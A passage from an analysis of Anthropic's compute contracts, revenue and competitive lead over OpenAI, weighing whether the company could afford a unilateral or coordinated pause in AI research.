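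Anthropic can leave the SpaceX agreements in spring 2027, but this weakens the argument only slightly because most of its other commitments would remain.

Existing models are a better defence. They earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Revenue at that level, plus the money from the November share sale, would cover the listed commitments until the end of 2030. But customers might leave if Anthropic stopped improving its models while its rivals continued. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

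By a rough estimate from Kaplan's data, Anthropic led OpenAI by about seven weeks in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on the internal index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, while Anthropic's Fable models had gained about 1.9 points a month since June. The true lead may be shorter, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as sold to the public. On this estimate, Anthropic would fall well behind if it alone paused for six months.

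A six-week delay sets Anthropic back less than this suggests, because it already has a better model that it hasn't released. Its strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, according to 机器之心, which is more than three months of progress beyond Fable 5.2 at the same rate. Anthropic could release that model while the next generation waits, provided its safeguards were ready. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, and Anthropic does not know how it would score on the index.

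Another reply is that Anthropic could move research chips to serving customers. This would make a research pause cheaper in the short run, because Anthropic would need fewer of its expensive short-term rentals.

The same reply works less well as the long-term contracts begin. If serving customers took a third of compute spending in the third quarter, it costs about $13 billion a year at that rate, while $69.8 billion falls due in the first year. Customers would have to use about five times as much compute to fill the capacity if none of it went to research. Revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, so fivefold growth isn't absurd, but Anthropic was releasing better models throughout that year, and developing those takes research.

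Amodei's main answer is a coordinated strategy, which he wrote in his September essay would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the same limits applied to every serious competitor, customers would have less reason to leave Claude, and the seven-week lead would matter much less.

A slowdown that applied to every AI developer would protect Anthropic's position among its rivals, but not necessarily its growth. From October 2027, Anthropic needs about $134 billion of revenue a year to avoid drawing on its cash. If slower progress also slowed adoption across the industry, Anthropic might miss that figure even if it lost no customers to OpenAI. The contracts therefore give Anthropic a reason to support a law that binds every developer, but to prefer a mild one. These are inferences about its incentives, and Amodei has not said that the contracts influenced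 his proposals.

Amodei would deny that Anthropic wants to stay ahead only for commercial reasons. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices, and he says this works best if Anthropic is a leader. Mowshowitz replied that by leading, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that its safety practices are too weak to justify this. In Amodei's view, the capacity supports Anthropic's mission as well as its sales, so he would have a reason to keep buying it even without pressure from the contracts.

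So far Anthropic has shown more restraint than Mowshowitz expected in October. It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when a cautious new public company might have avoided bad news. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh noted that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, but one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.
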